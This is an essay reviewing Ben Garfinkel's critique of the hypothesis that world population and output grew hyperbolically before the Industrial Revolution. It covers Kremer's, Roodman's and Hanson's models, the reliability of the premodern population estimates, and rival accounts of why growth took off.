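# Ben Garfinkel's critique of hyperbolic-growth readings of economic history

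## The claim that world output has grown hyperbolically

Ben Garfinkel is a researcher in the longtermist community, a loose network of people who give great weight to humanity's distant future. In September 2020 he posted *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long review of premodern economic growth, on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The review disputes what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to the economy's size from the beginnings of farming to the 20th century. He found very little evidence for such a trend before the Industrial Revolution. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around that event, but he judged that a one-off change from slow to fast growth fits the record at least as well as the hyperbolic trend does.

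Forecasters care about the shape of past growth because it affects how likely another acceleration seems. If growth has been speeding up for ten thousand years as the economy got larger, another acceleration would continue an old pattern. There is less reason to expect a further change if growth changed only once. Longtermists had usually taken the hyperbolic trend as evidence that growth would accelerate again, and Garfinkel thought the answer mattered for problems as different as climate change, great power competition and the risks of AI.

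### The growth equation

The whole dispute turns on one equation:

growth rate = s × size^B

Size can mean population or gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. The constant s sets the general pace of growth. The scale exponent B determines how strongly growth speeds up as size increases. Each doubling of size multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. When B is 0, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. When B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and size would reach infinity at a finite date if the trend continued. The three economies in the table all start with a growth rate of 3% a year.

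| B | Each doubling of size multiplies the growth rate by | Length of the first three doublings | Time left to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23, 23 and 23 years | never |
| 0.55 | about 1.46 | 19, 13 and 9 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 2 | 17, 8 and 4 years | 33 years |

Output can become infinite in a finite time, as in the last column, because when B is above 0, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings can then fit into a finite span, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

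A change of variable gives the exact date. Write y for size and track x = y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Under the growth equation, x falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. It therefore hits zero on a definite date, and when x is zero, y is infinite. From a starting size y₀ the wait is y₀^(−B) / (s × B), the formula given by Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Since the current growth rate is s × y₀^B, the wait simplifies to

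time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 3% annual growth, the equation predicts infinite output in 1/0.03, or about 33 years, if B = 1, and in 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, if B = 0.55. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the equation must fail before then. People dispute whether it described the past.

Garfinkel defines the hypothesis as B = 1. In a comment under the post, David Roodman, the economist behind the formula above, objected that this is too narrow. An economy with B between 0 and 1 also reaches infinity in finite time, so a reader could mistake evidence against one particular speed of acceleration for evidence against acceleration in general. Roodman is right about the mathematics. But the alternative that interests Garfinkel is a step up in growth around the Industrial Revolution, with no steady dependence on the economy's size before then. That alternative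 is a rival to B = 0.55 as much as to B = 1.

### From a doomsday date to an economic model

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot became the first to fit this equation to human population, half in jest. They used estimates of world population covering two thousand years and concluded that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe this.

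The serious argument underneath was that population growth depends on how people affect one another. Exponential growth need not involve any such interaction. Two groups that each grow at 1% a year still grow at 1% after they merge. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's innovations, which speeds it up. If the copying matters more, a larger population grows faster, and the fitted value of B was about 1.

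World population stopped following the hyperbolic curve within a decade. Roodman (2020) recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

Von Foerster and his colleagues were electrical engineers and offered no economic model. Three decades later, the economist Michael Kremer offered one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which is Garfinkel's main target. Garfinkel wrote nearly all of his review before Roodman's work came out. The simple case of Kremer's model takes four steps.

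1. More people produce more ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million, so everyone can share it. The level of technology, A, therefore grows at the rate g × p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person.
2. Ideas raise output. With the amount of land fixed, output is A × p^α. The exponent α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then A × p^(α−1).
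3. Output becomes people. In a Malthusian economy extra output leads to more people and leaves income per person near subsistence. Kremer assumes that population adjusts at once, which keeps A × p^(α−1) constant. Population must then grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If 1−α, the share of output that goes to land, is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
4. Together these give: population growth rate = [g/(1−α)] × p.

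This gives the growth equation with B = 1. As long as the economy remains Malthusian, income per person stays fixed and output grows at the same rate as population, so the same equation applies to GWP.

The value 1 for B depends on the first step, which assumes that a given number of inventors always improves technology by the same percentage. Kremer also considers a case, suggested by the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed absolute amount to technology, so the same number of inventors yields an ever smaller percentage gain. Population growth is then proportional to p^α, and if α is two thirds, B falls to about 0.67. Growth still accelerates, but less sharply. An estimate of B below 1 is therefore consistent with the theory that more people produce more ideas.

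Kremer does not predict an infinite population either. In his fuller model, population takes time to respond to income. Technology eventually grows faster than population can, so incomes rise and richer parents have fewer children. He offers this as the reason population growth slowed after the 1960s.

To test the model, Kremer assembled world population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and regressed the growth rate in each interval on the population at its start. He rejected the hypothesis that population has no bearing on growth. When he estimated the exponent from data up to 1960, he got B = 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, the estimate that Roodman cites. With other end dates and weightings, the estimate ranged from 0.907 to 1.43. Kremer advised treating these estimates with caution, since quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well.

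Kremer also offered evidence that does not rely on growth rates over time. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in order of land area, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of that ordering arising by chance at 1 in 120. However, the sample is small, and the five regions differed in much besides size. The comparison also supports the link between population and invention more directly than it supports a smooth curve of worldwide growth.

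Kremer anticipated the rival explanation that Garfinkel later pressed. He conceded that a series of particular historical events, which sped up technological progress in some periods and slowed it in others, might account for the same data. But he saw no reason to give up a simple model that was based in economic theory and already fit the data. The strength of this reply depends on how well the early data distinguish between the two explanations, which is the focus of Garfinkel's review.

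### Roodman's random shocks

Roodman was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, when he took up the problem. He thought Kremer's was the only earlier work to apply proper econometrics to it, but he found an inconsistency in Kremer's regression, which attaches a separate random error to the growth rate in each interval. In reality, a shock in one period changes the size of the economy, and so changes its growth in every later period. A plague, for example, leaves fewer people to produce ideas, which slows later growth, and the effect compounds.

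Roodman therefore built the shocks into the growth process itself. Informally, his equation reads

growth rate = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a constant that allows for depreciation, the wearing out or loss of whatever makes the economy productive. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one feeds into all later growth. The fitted model yields a whole range of possible histories from the same starting point. In some of them growth takes off thousands of years earlier than it really did.

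He fitted the equation to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Three other versions of the data, which start earlier or include every year after 1950, gave estimates from 0.43 to 0.63.

The gap between 0.55 and Kremer's 1.22 probably has little to do with the statistical method. When Roodman applied Kremer's kind of regression to histories he had simulated with his own model, it overstated B by only 0.019 on average. But they used different data. Kremer's covered population over a million years and ended in 1960, just before population growth slowed, while Roodman's covered output over twelve thousand years and ended in 2019.

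Their premodern evidence still overlaps heavily. Both relied on the population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and Roodman's early GWP is roughly that population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person. The two estimates therefore do not independently confirm each other, and doubts about the population figures weaken both. Roodman checked what would happen if the old figures were all too high or all too low, by as much as a factor of 2.7 for the earliest, and B moved only between 0.49 and 0.62. But the check does not cover errors that differ from one date to the next, which can create or hide an acceleration.

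Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, a close fit for so simple a model. Roodman then ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next observation. With data up to 1700, the real GWP of 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though each new fit included the earlier growth. Observations since 1990 have been persistently low in the simulated range. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. Roodman concluded that 19th-century growth had broken with the past, and in his comment on Garfinkel's post he acknowledged that accelerations may be best seen as episodes.

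Roodman also tested his model against plain exponential growth and decisively rejected the latter. Garfinkel points out, however, that he is not arguing for a growth rate that stayed constant throughout history. If growth was slow for millennia and then stepped up, the same test would still reject plain exponential growth.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already modelled history as a series of such steps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). In his model, the world economy is a combination of sectors, each doubling at its own steady pace. A fast-growing sector starts out too small to notice. Eventually it outgrows the older one, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises to the new pace and stays there. Within each growth mode B is 0, and growth accelerates only during the transition from one mode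 to the next.

Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world product reaching back to two million BC. The first is a sum of four exponential terms, while the second uses three and lets each transition be sharp or gradual. The figures below come from the 3 May 2000 revision of his paper.

| | Four terms added together | Three modes with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting doubles every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
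| Farming doubles every | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate term doubles every | 58 years | none |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

A substantially newer version followed in October 2000. In its abstract, Hanson keeps both models, and each mode still grows about a hundred times faster than the one before. In a later blog post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, he rounds the doubling times to 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry.

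The 58-year term has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson suspects it is there only because a plain sum of exponentials switches too abruptly to match the slow arrival of industry. He prefers the three-mode version, in which the change from hunting to farming is sharp and the change from farming to industry is very gradual. In that version, industry does not make up most of the economy until 2020, which is why industry's underlying doubling time of 6.3 years is much shorter than the roughly 15 years observed. So the Industrial Revolution is gradual even in the leading model of separate growth modes.

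Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to the same series. Its average error was 10%, and it went to infinity in 2004. But Hanson's exponential models have more room to adjust, so the comparison is less damaging to the hyperbolic reading than it appears. Each exponential term needs a starting level and a growth rate, so a model with four terms has eight free parameters, as does a model with three terms and two settings for the transitions. A hyperbola of the form given earlier has three (s, B and a starting size). Extra parameters nearly always reduce the error, whether or not they capture anything real.

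One guard against this is to fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, Hanson's four-term model implied that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version that he prefers implied only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the full arrival of industry forty years too late. The first result is impressive, but the test covers a century when industrial growth was already under way, so it reveals little about whether growth before 1700 came in steps.

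Roodman raises a deeper objection to nearly all of this literature. An average error does not show how probable the data are under each model, because calculating that probability requires the model to specify how observations may depart from the curve. Hanson's 10% measures the distance from a smooth hyperbola that makes no allowance for shocks. In Roodman's version, a bad century permanently moves the economy onto a lower path, so a long run of observations below the smooth curve is to be expected.

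## Garfinkel's test against the population data

### The source of the early numbers

Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from a single book, McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones set out to estimate the population of every modern country back to 400 BCE, but for earlier dates they give only world totals and some regional ones. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come from one speculative paragraph.

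The atlas supports Garfinkel. In their global overview, McEvedy and Jones put population growth at nearly 50% in the fifth millennium BCE and about 100% in each of the next three. They estimate that population then doubled in 500 years and passed 100 million in 500 BCE. Kremer's figures match, rising from 5 million people in 5000 BCE to 7, 14, 27 and 50 million at thousand-year intervals, and then to 100 million in 500 BCE. McEvedy and Jones give no evidence for these growth rates beyond a graph of the same curve.

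McEvedy and Jones base their starting figure, 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, on the population density of gorillas, which is about one per square kilometre. They assume early humans lived at a tenth of that density because they ate meat, and meat-eaters need more land than plant-eaters. They guess that a quarter of the 68 million square kilometres open to *Homo erectus* was habitable, which gives 1.7 million people. Humans later spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled their territory. An allowance for better weather brings the total to about 4 million.

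McEvedy and Jones acknowledged this, writing that nobody could call such figures reliable in the statistician's sense. They added "Well, not often" to their claim that they had not simply pulled the figures out of the sky.

Their most consequential guess is that world population was 170 million in 1 CE. The five earlier estimates they cite average nearly 300 million. They defend the low figure partly from their study of the Roman world and partly because it better fits the rising curve that, in their view, everyone accepts. Using the figure to infer the shape of the curve is therefore circular.

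In 2023 the economic historian Timothy Guinnane published a critique of the atlas in the *Journal of Economic History* and reached a conclusion similar to Garfinkel's. He notes, for example, that McEvedy and Jones admit to having almost no data on Germany before the late Middle Ages, yet give it a population for the year 1. He also calculated the growth rates that their country figures imply and found that 35% of countries have the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Guinnane infers that McEvedy and Jones often chose a growth rate first and calculated the population from it. To the extent that they did, a regression of growth on population recovers their assumptions about growth. He mainly criticizes economists who use the figures for individual countries, but the world totals that Kremer used are no more reliable.

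Other datasets provide little independent check. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry compared six sets of population estimates and found that two widely used databases, Angus Maddison's and HYDE 3.2, reuse the atlas for much of the premodern period. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from decades earlier. Newberry concluded that few, if any, of the available series are properly independent. He drew heavily on notes by Garfinkel and Roodman, so his conclusion is not fully independent of theirs.

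Kremer repeated his regression on three other population series, by Edward Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand, and population predicted growth in all of them. But these series have similar weaknesses. According to Newberry, Durand judged that most of Clark's estimates rested on assumed growth rates. McEvedy and Jones suspected that Deevey had read his figure for 1 CE off a curve.

### Growth before 1750

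Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to the old population figures, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one data point at a time. The estimate of B is not significantly above 0 until the data reach about 1750, though it is significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

The growth rates in Kremer's table help explain this result, since it is hard to find a steady rise in them. Population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, then more slowly, and not at all between 200 and 400 CE. Growth first exceeded its earlier peak in the 11th century, at 0.19% a year. It stopped again in the 13th century, and the Black Death made it negative in the 14th. McEvedy and Jones describe this history as cycles in which population climbs, overshoots and stalls.

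If the data are reliable, Garfinkel's interval rules out B = 1. But a B of 0.3 lies well inside it, so the interval does not show that premodern growth was exponential.

The data points cover very unequal lengths of time, so Garfinkel also tried weighting each one by the length of its interval. B is then significantly above 0 for most end dates, although still below 1. This result comes mostly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which gets a large weight because it makes up more than 40% of the time between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Population grew by only 0.0045% a year in that interval, compared with 0.034% a year in the next thousand years. When Garfinkel removed the interval, B was again not significantly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

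That interval covers the early transition to farming, so even if the figures are right, the later speed-up could reflect a one-off change in how people lived. The figures that define the interval, 4 million and 5 million people, are also among the least reliable in the series.

Kremer had reported a stronger result than Garfinkel's. In his own weighted regression, population significantly predicted growth at every end date after 4000 BCE. But his sample starts in one million BCE and includes hundreds of thousands of years in which forager populations hardly grew. The contrast between these foragers and the farmers who followed probably explains much of the difference between the two results. If so, Kremer's regression has the same problem as the 10,000 to 5000 BCE interval, on a larger scale.

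Garfinkel also compared how well an exponential and a hyperbola with B = 1 fit the data. The exponential fits better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. If the 10,000 BCE figure is included, the two fit about equally badly. He puts little weight on any of these results because he considers many of the data points close to armchair guesses.

### How a single jump produces a B above 0

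Kremer's main estimates of B use data that run well past the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel argues that such estimates cannot separate a hyperbolic trend from a one-off change, because a large, lasting rise in the growth rate will usually push B above 0. His example is a population that does not grow before 1700 and grows at a steady 2% a year afterwards.

The table works through this example using 50-year intervals from 1200 to 1950. The last column gives the growth rates from the curve of the form s × size^B with the smallest total squared error.

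| Start of interval | Size (1700 = 100) | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 to 1650 (ten intervals) | 100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| 1700 | 100 | 2% | 0.45% |
| 1750 | 269 | 2% | 0.69% |
| 1800 | 724 | 2% | 1.06% |
| 1850 | 1,950 | 2% | 1.62% |
| 1900 | 5,248 | 2% | 2.48% |

The fitted B is about 0.43, which would normally mean hyperbolic growth. But population size has no effect on growth in this example, since the population grows more than fiftyfold after 1700 while its growth rate stays the same. B is positive because the years of zero growth all have a small population, while most of the years of 2% growth have a larger one. A curve that rises with population size therefore fits better than a flat line, reducing the squared error by more than 40%. The exact value of B depends on the number of intervals included.

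A hyperbolic history would also give a B above 0, so a positive estimate from the full series doesn't distinguish between the two readings. Garfinkel therefore concentrates on the premodern data, where Kremer's theory, unlike most of its rivals, predicts that growth was already speeding up.

In a reply under the post, Roodman thought this criticism of Kremer was overstated. His call for an explicit model of the errors, which he also made about Hanson's fits, applies here too. Standard regressions assume that errors are independent of one another. Garfinkel's example badly violates this assumption, because the fitted curve is too high for ten intervals in a row and then too low for the next four. Checking the errors would show that something was wrong with the curve. Kremer did check his errors, and Garfinkel's example does not address those checks.

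Kremer's checks, however, gave mixed results, which allow for a jump but don't establish one. The Durbin-Watson statistic is about 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 when they resemble each other. It is about 0.7 in the example above. In Kremer's two main regressions on the full sample it is 1.10 and 0.84, which he thought might reflect a break in the relationship around 200 BCE. The statistic gives no sign of related errors when he uses only 11 evenly spaced periods. He also tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full sample, but could find one when he ended the data in 1960. He thought it plausible that research productivity had risen around the Industrial Revolution.

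In his reply to Roodman, Garfinkel said that he had meant to criticise only Kremer's main regressions. He agreed that B above 0 is the more important hypothesis. He had begun by investigating B = 1 and only partly revised the document to test B above 0 instead. As a result, he mostly tests B above 0 against the population figures and B = 1 against the archaeological evidence, which is too rough to reveal a weaker acceleration. He conceded that this mixture could mislead readers.

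He also admitted that he had never said what would count as confirming the hypothesis. He proposed that, at a minimum, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic model of random shocks. The upper end of his own interval is about 0.5, so his result is borderline by this standard. The interval also relies on simple, normally distributed errors, and he acknowledged that Roodman's method might give a different answer.

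### Christiano's comparison of long periods

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a draft of the review, thought regression was the wrong method. Growth over short intervals is so noisy that the noise can hide a real acceleration. He preferred to compare growth over the longest possible periods.

Under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he wrote that if population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. Estimates of the early population are uncertain, but not by nearly enough to allow an increase that large, so growth must have been slower before 1 CE than after it.

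Kremer had made a similar comparison because he anticipated the objection that his trend began only with industrialization. He calculated that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600.

Both arguments depend heavily on the population in 1 CE. If the true figure was higher, more of the growth came before that date and less after it. The next table repeats the calculations with McEvedy and Jones's figure of 170 million and with the 300 million that earlier authors favoured. The other populations are the ones Kremer used.

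| | 170 million in 1 CE | 300 million in 1 CE |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.037% | 0.043% |
| Annual growth, 1 to 1600 CE | 0.073% | 0.037% |
| Total growth, 1 to 1700 CE | 3.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Growth over the previous 10,000 years at the same pace | about 1,800-fold | about 65-fold |
| Growth over those years in the estimates | 43-fold | 75-fold |

Kremer's figures give less growth after 1 CE than Christiano assumed, but Christiano's argument still works if the population that year was 170 million. If it was 300 million, growth slowed slightly after 1 CE instead of accelerating. The best long-run evidence for premodern acceleration in these data therefore depends on the 170 million estimate, which McEvedy and Jones chose against the consensus of their time, partly because of the shape of the population curve.

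Christiano noted that if population only doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, the same pace would imply roughly 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is far more plausible. He thought it quite possible that the figure for 1 CE was off by a factor of two, and he provisionally accepted Garfinkel's view that the data cannot settle whether growth sped up between the two revolutions. For him, this removed one piece of evidence for acceleration but was not evidence against it. Garfinkel added that even if the data were accurate, one unusually fast period might be noise.

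### Radiocarbon and genetic evidence

Archaeology provides evidence that does not depend on the atlas. Larger populations tend to leave more remains, so researchers count the charcoal, bones and other deposits that radiocarbon tests date to each period. They correct for the loss of older deposits and treat changes in the count as changes in population.

Garfinkel read the graphs and summary statistics in several such studies but did not run his own statistical analysis. Most of the graphs contain a large, concentrated burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many, the population then levels off or falls. The average growth rate over the few thousand years around a burst is about the same as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. That would mean growth accelerated little, if at all, between the first farmers and the late Middle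 Ages.

An abstract for *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* gives a long-term worldwide population growth rate of 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, or a doubling about every 1,700 years. B = 0 predicts a constant rate, although a long-run average could hide a gradual change. The study also found that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. This also counts against Hanson's growth modes, since in his model the farming economy grows more than 200 times as fast as the hunting economy.

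Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel on the project, later tested Kremer's theory against radiocarbon data in his master's thesis. He found that larger populations did not reliably grow faster. There were a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, including thousands of years in China after farming began, and no clear overall pattern until the last few hundred years. When he shared the thesis on the EA Forum, he warned that it had many caveats and was not especially well done. He had been ill and working part-time while he wrote it, and had rushed the end. As far as he remembered, the main results held and only minor points needed fixing. The thesis is the most direct test of Kremer's theory on these data, but Lintz's warnings are a good reason to treat it as preliminary.

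Regional stagnation is also weaker evidence against Kremer than it may seem, because his model concerns the whole population that shares ideas, and bursts of growth at different dates in different regions can add up to a smooth rise in the world total. Kremer ran separate regressions for Europe, China and India from 200 BCE to 1975 and found that growth rose with population in each. That period includes industrialisation, so Garfinkel's objection to the world regressions applies to these as well. However, Kremer reports that the link was already significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750.

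Christiano doubted that the bursts showed separate stages of growth. The turning point falls at a different date in each region, and when he simulated growth models with random shocks, individual runs looked much like the archaeological graphs. Two unrelated curves can fit such a run well even when one continuous process produced it. He also suspected that researchers date the start of "intensive agriculture" by when growth picks up. If so, the fact that it coincides with the burst explains nothing. Garfinkel did not know whether researchers date it this way.

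Forager populations can also boom and collapse. In *Repeated long-term population growth overshoots and recessions among hunter-gatherers*, Freeman, Mauldin and colleagues (2023) suggest that when people work harder to get more food, each person gains a surplus in the short run, but the population becomes less able to settle smoothly at a stable size. They give this mechanism a preliminary test in Central Texas. A burst of growth followed by a decline therefore need not mark the arrival of a new kind of economy.

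A more basic worry is that the number of remains depends on how people lived as well as how many there were. A group that settles down and makes new kinds of objects may leave more behind without growing. Christiano expected not to trust the method for periods when ways of life were changing, which are the periods at issue. Newberry thinks the archaeological record can support estimates for particular regions and times but is too patchy for world population over many millennia. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for choosing between the two readings.

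Garfinkel had also hoped to use genetic evidence. Geneticists can estimate a group's past "effective population size" from variation in people's DNA, and he thought this might at least rise and fall with the number of people alive. A commenter explained that it need not, because effective population size is a technical measure of genetic diversity, and for humans it is only around 10,000. If a growing tribe with better farming wipes out a distant neighbour, the total population can rise while diversity, and with it the effective size, collapses. Ancient DNA suggests that such replacements happened often. Garfinkel agreed that researchers probably cannot infer trends in the actual number of people from the genetic data.

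## One continuous process or separate growth transitions

The population record is not enough to determine whether growth was speeding up before industry, so the choice between one continuous process and separate transitions depends largely on which explanation of the Industrial Revolution is more believable. Garfinkel compares two explanations in an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

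On the stable dynamics view, growth worked in essentially the same way from the first farmers to the 20th century. Growth rates rose unevenly throughout, most likely because larger populations came up with more ideas, and the Industrial Revolution was a period of rapid increase within the same process. On the phase transition view, the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works. Growth went from slow to fast fairly quickly because a barrier fell, the economy passed a tipping point, or a new feedback loop began.

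Garfinkel leans toward a phase transition, though he finds the idea vague and inelegant and doesn't think it much more plausible than a noisy hyperbolic trend. The idea also doesn't specify what earlier growth looked like. Hanson's three exponentials are the neatest possibility. Another is three S-curves, in which growth slows within each era until a breakthrough lets it surge. Growth may also have followed no regular pattern, with a rough ceiling on its rate. Garfinkel finds this third possibility the most likely, but it is also the hardest to test because it rules out little except long periods of growth above the ceiling.

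Garfinkel gives five reasons to take the idea of a phase transition seriously. Prominent economic historians describe such a transition, the Industrial Revolution began in one small country, and modern countries of similar size grow at very different rates. Economists can also build models that produce transitions, and premodern economies seem to have grown for different reasons and under tighter limits on energy.

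### Allen's and Mokyr's accounts

The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen both describe a break but disagree about its cause. Mokyr emphasises the supply of inventions. Earlier breakthroughs, such as the water mill and the printing press, often transformed an industry before progress slowed. In the 18th century, practical and scientific knowledge began to feed each other, so inventions kept leading to more inventions.

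Allen emphasises demand. The blog The Roots of Progress illustrates its role with an imaginary slave owner who turns down the steam engine because he has plenty of labour and little fuel to spare.

1. Expanding trade caused a boom in England, especially in textiles, and pushed wages unusually high.
2. High wages made it worthwhile to invent machines that saved labour.
3. England had large, accessible coal reserves, so the machines were cheap to run.
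4. Work in manufacturing and trade also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate.
5. The new machines raised productivity and therefore wages, which strengthened the reason to invent more of them. Growth that had begun with trade now sustained itself through invention, and it spread to other countries.

Prices alone can decide whether a machine gets built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine replaces ten workers, burns 100 tonnes of coal a year and costs £30 a year to own. In a country where workers earn £10 a year and coal costs £0.40 a tonne, the engine saves £100 a year in wages and costs £70. In a country where workers earn £5 and coal costs £0.80, it saves £50 and costs £110, so nobody there would build it even if they had the plans.

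This would explain why fairly simple inventions appeared so late. The blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, points out that the early technology was not very sophisticated, so its absence from earlier times and other places needs explaining. He also stresses that Allen's model includes many causes, and that high wages are the distinctive one.

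Population plays nearly opposite roles in Kremer's and Allen's accounts. In Kremer's, more people means more inventors, while in Allen's, a crowded Malthusian economy makes labour cheap, which weakens the incentive to invent machines.

Allen's account mainly explains why growth rose from the 19th century onward, but growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800. Garfinkel attributes that earlier rise largely to wider trade and to the Columbian exchange, the movement of crops and animals between the Americas and the Old World. He agrees that coal mattered little until the 19th century. Christiano replied that if growth had already accelerated a great deal before the tipping point, that acceleration was most of what he wanted to understand and forecast.

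The historians' agreement is only moderate evidence. Garfinkel says that he has not read widely in the field, that the historians' evidence is far from great, and that their stories only partly overlap. Some growth theorists appear to favour stable dynamics.

### Britain, China and the size of countries

If larger populations produce more ideas, it seems odd that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. China was similarly advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet historians usually think it made negligible technological progress at the time.

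Kremer's theory applies to the whole population that shares ideas, though, and Britain could use inventions from across Eurasia. The theory therefore predicts when growth will accelerate in the connected world much better than it predicts where. Kremer's own regional comparison used societies that had no contact with one another, unlike Britain and China.

Modern countries raise a similar problem. Garfinkel notes that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, mainly because the two countries have different institutions. The economist Daron Acemoglu concludes in his growth textbook that theories based on scale can at best explain growth in the world as a whole. He argues that if scale caused modern growth, it should also explain where and when that growth began.

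The Korean case shows that bad institutions can hold growth far below what is possible. Garfinkel suggests that such barriers once affected every country. That is plausible, but modern differences between countries can't establish it, and a stable-dynamics theorist can treat those differences as local variation around a world trend.

Commenters under the post also argued over whether China was close to industrialising in 1700. One said that both Europe and China were growing at an unprecedented pace, and that China would probably have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe. According to this commenter, Europe's population grew 60% between 1000 and 1500 and another 60% by 1700, while China's more than doubled in the 18th century.

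Garfinkel doubted that Europe's early modern growth was unprecedented. In McEvedy and Jones's estimates, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, growing about 0.35% a year, compared with 0.24% for Europe between 1500 and 1700. He also cited estimates that put income per person in England in 1700 at roughly China's level in 1000.

Garfinkel attributed much of China's 18th-century growth to maize and potatoes, which farmers could plant on land too poor for rice or wheat, and little of it to technology. By one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. He thought nearly all economic historians agree that China was not about to industrialise, though he warned of hindsight bias and large errors in the numbers.

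The commenter accepted that China's fast growth looked like a blip, but still thought China had a good chance of innovating and growing rapidly again within 500 years. Over ten thousand years, a delay of 500 years is an ordinary fluctuation. In Roodman's simulations, which start in 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before 1 CE in about a quarter of the runs. An industrial revolution in China in 2200 would easily fit such a model. The Chinese evidence therefore counts against a smooth hyperbolic trend but is very weak evidence against a noisy one. A model with so much noise also does little to explain why industry arrived when it did.

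### What drove growth before industry

A history of the Chinese economy gave Garfinkel the impression that much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets. Farmers adopted early-ripening rice from Champa, in present-day Vietnam, and later adopted crops from the Americas. They turned marshes into paddies and terraced the hills. Better machines seem to have mattered much less.

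Mokyr (2003) argues in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change* that technology was not a major factor in growth before the Industrial Revolution, and that institutional change mattered more. Better markets raised output by letting people specialise and by increasing competition, a process economists call Smithian growth.

Energy also limited growth. Before fossil fuels were widely used, nearly all of it came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water supplied some, but nobody could store their power or send it far. Land therefore limited energy as well as food, and Garfinkel thinks fossil fuels removed a soft ceiling on growth. This fits the irregular pattern he favours, in which growth varied beneath an upper bound.

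Roodman replied to Garfinkel that Kremer's theory can accommodate much of this. Economists usually count anything that raises output from given inputs, including institutions and culture, as technology. More people may also mean more societies trying out different arrangements, which others can copy. Garfinkel doubted that institutions and culture accumulate the way ideas do, because deeper structural forces seem to shape them.

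Roodman's broad definition of technology fits Champa rice, a useful discovery that spread. It fits reclaimed marshes less well, because they add land and Kremer's model holds land fixed. The definition also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any cause of growth can count as technology.

### Models that produce a transition

Economists have written many models in which growth speeds up once. In some, industry overtakes farming after technology reaches a certain level. In others, a rise in capital per worker makes education worth paying for, or weak property rights discourage invention until those rights improve. According to Roodman, in most models of the major economic transitions, people divide their resources between two ways of producing things, such as agriculture and manufacturing.

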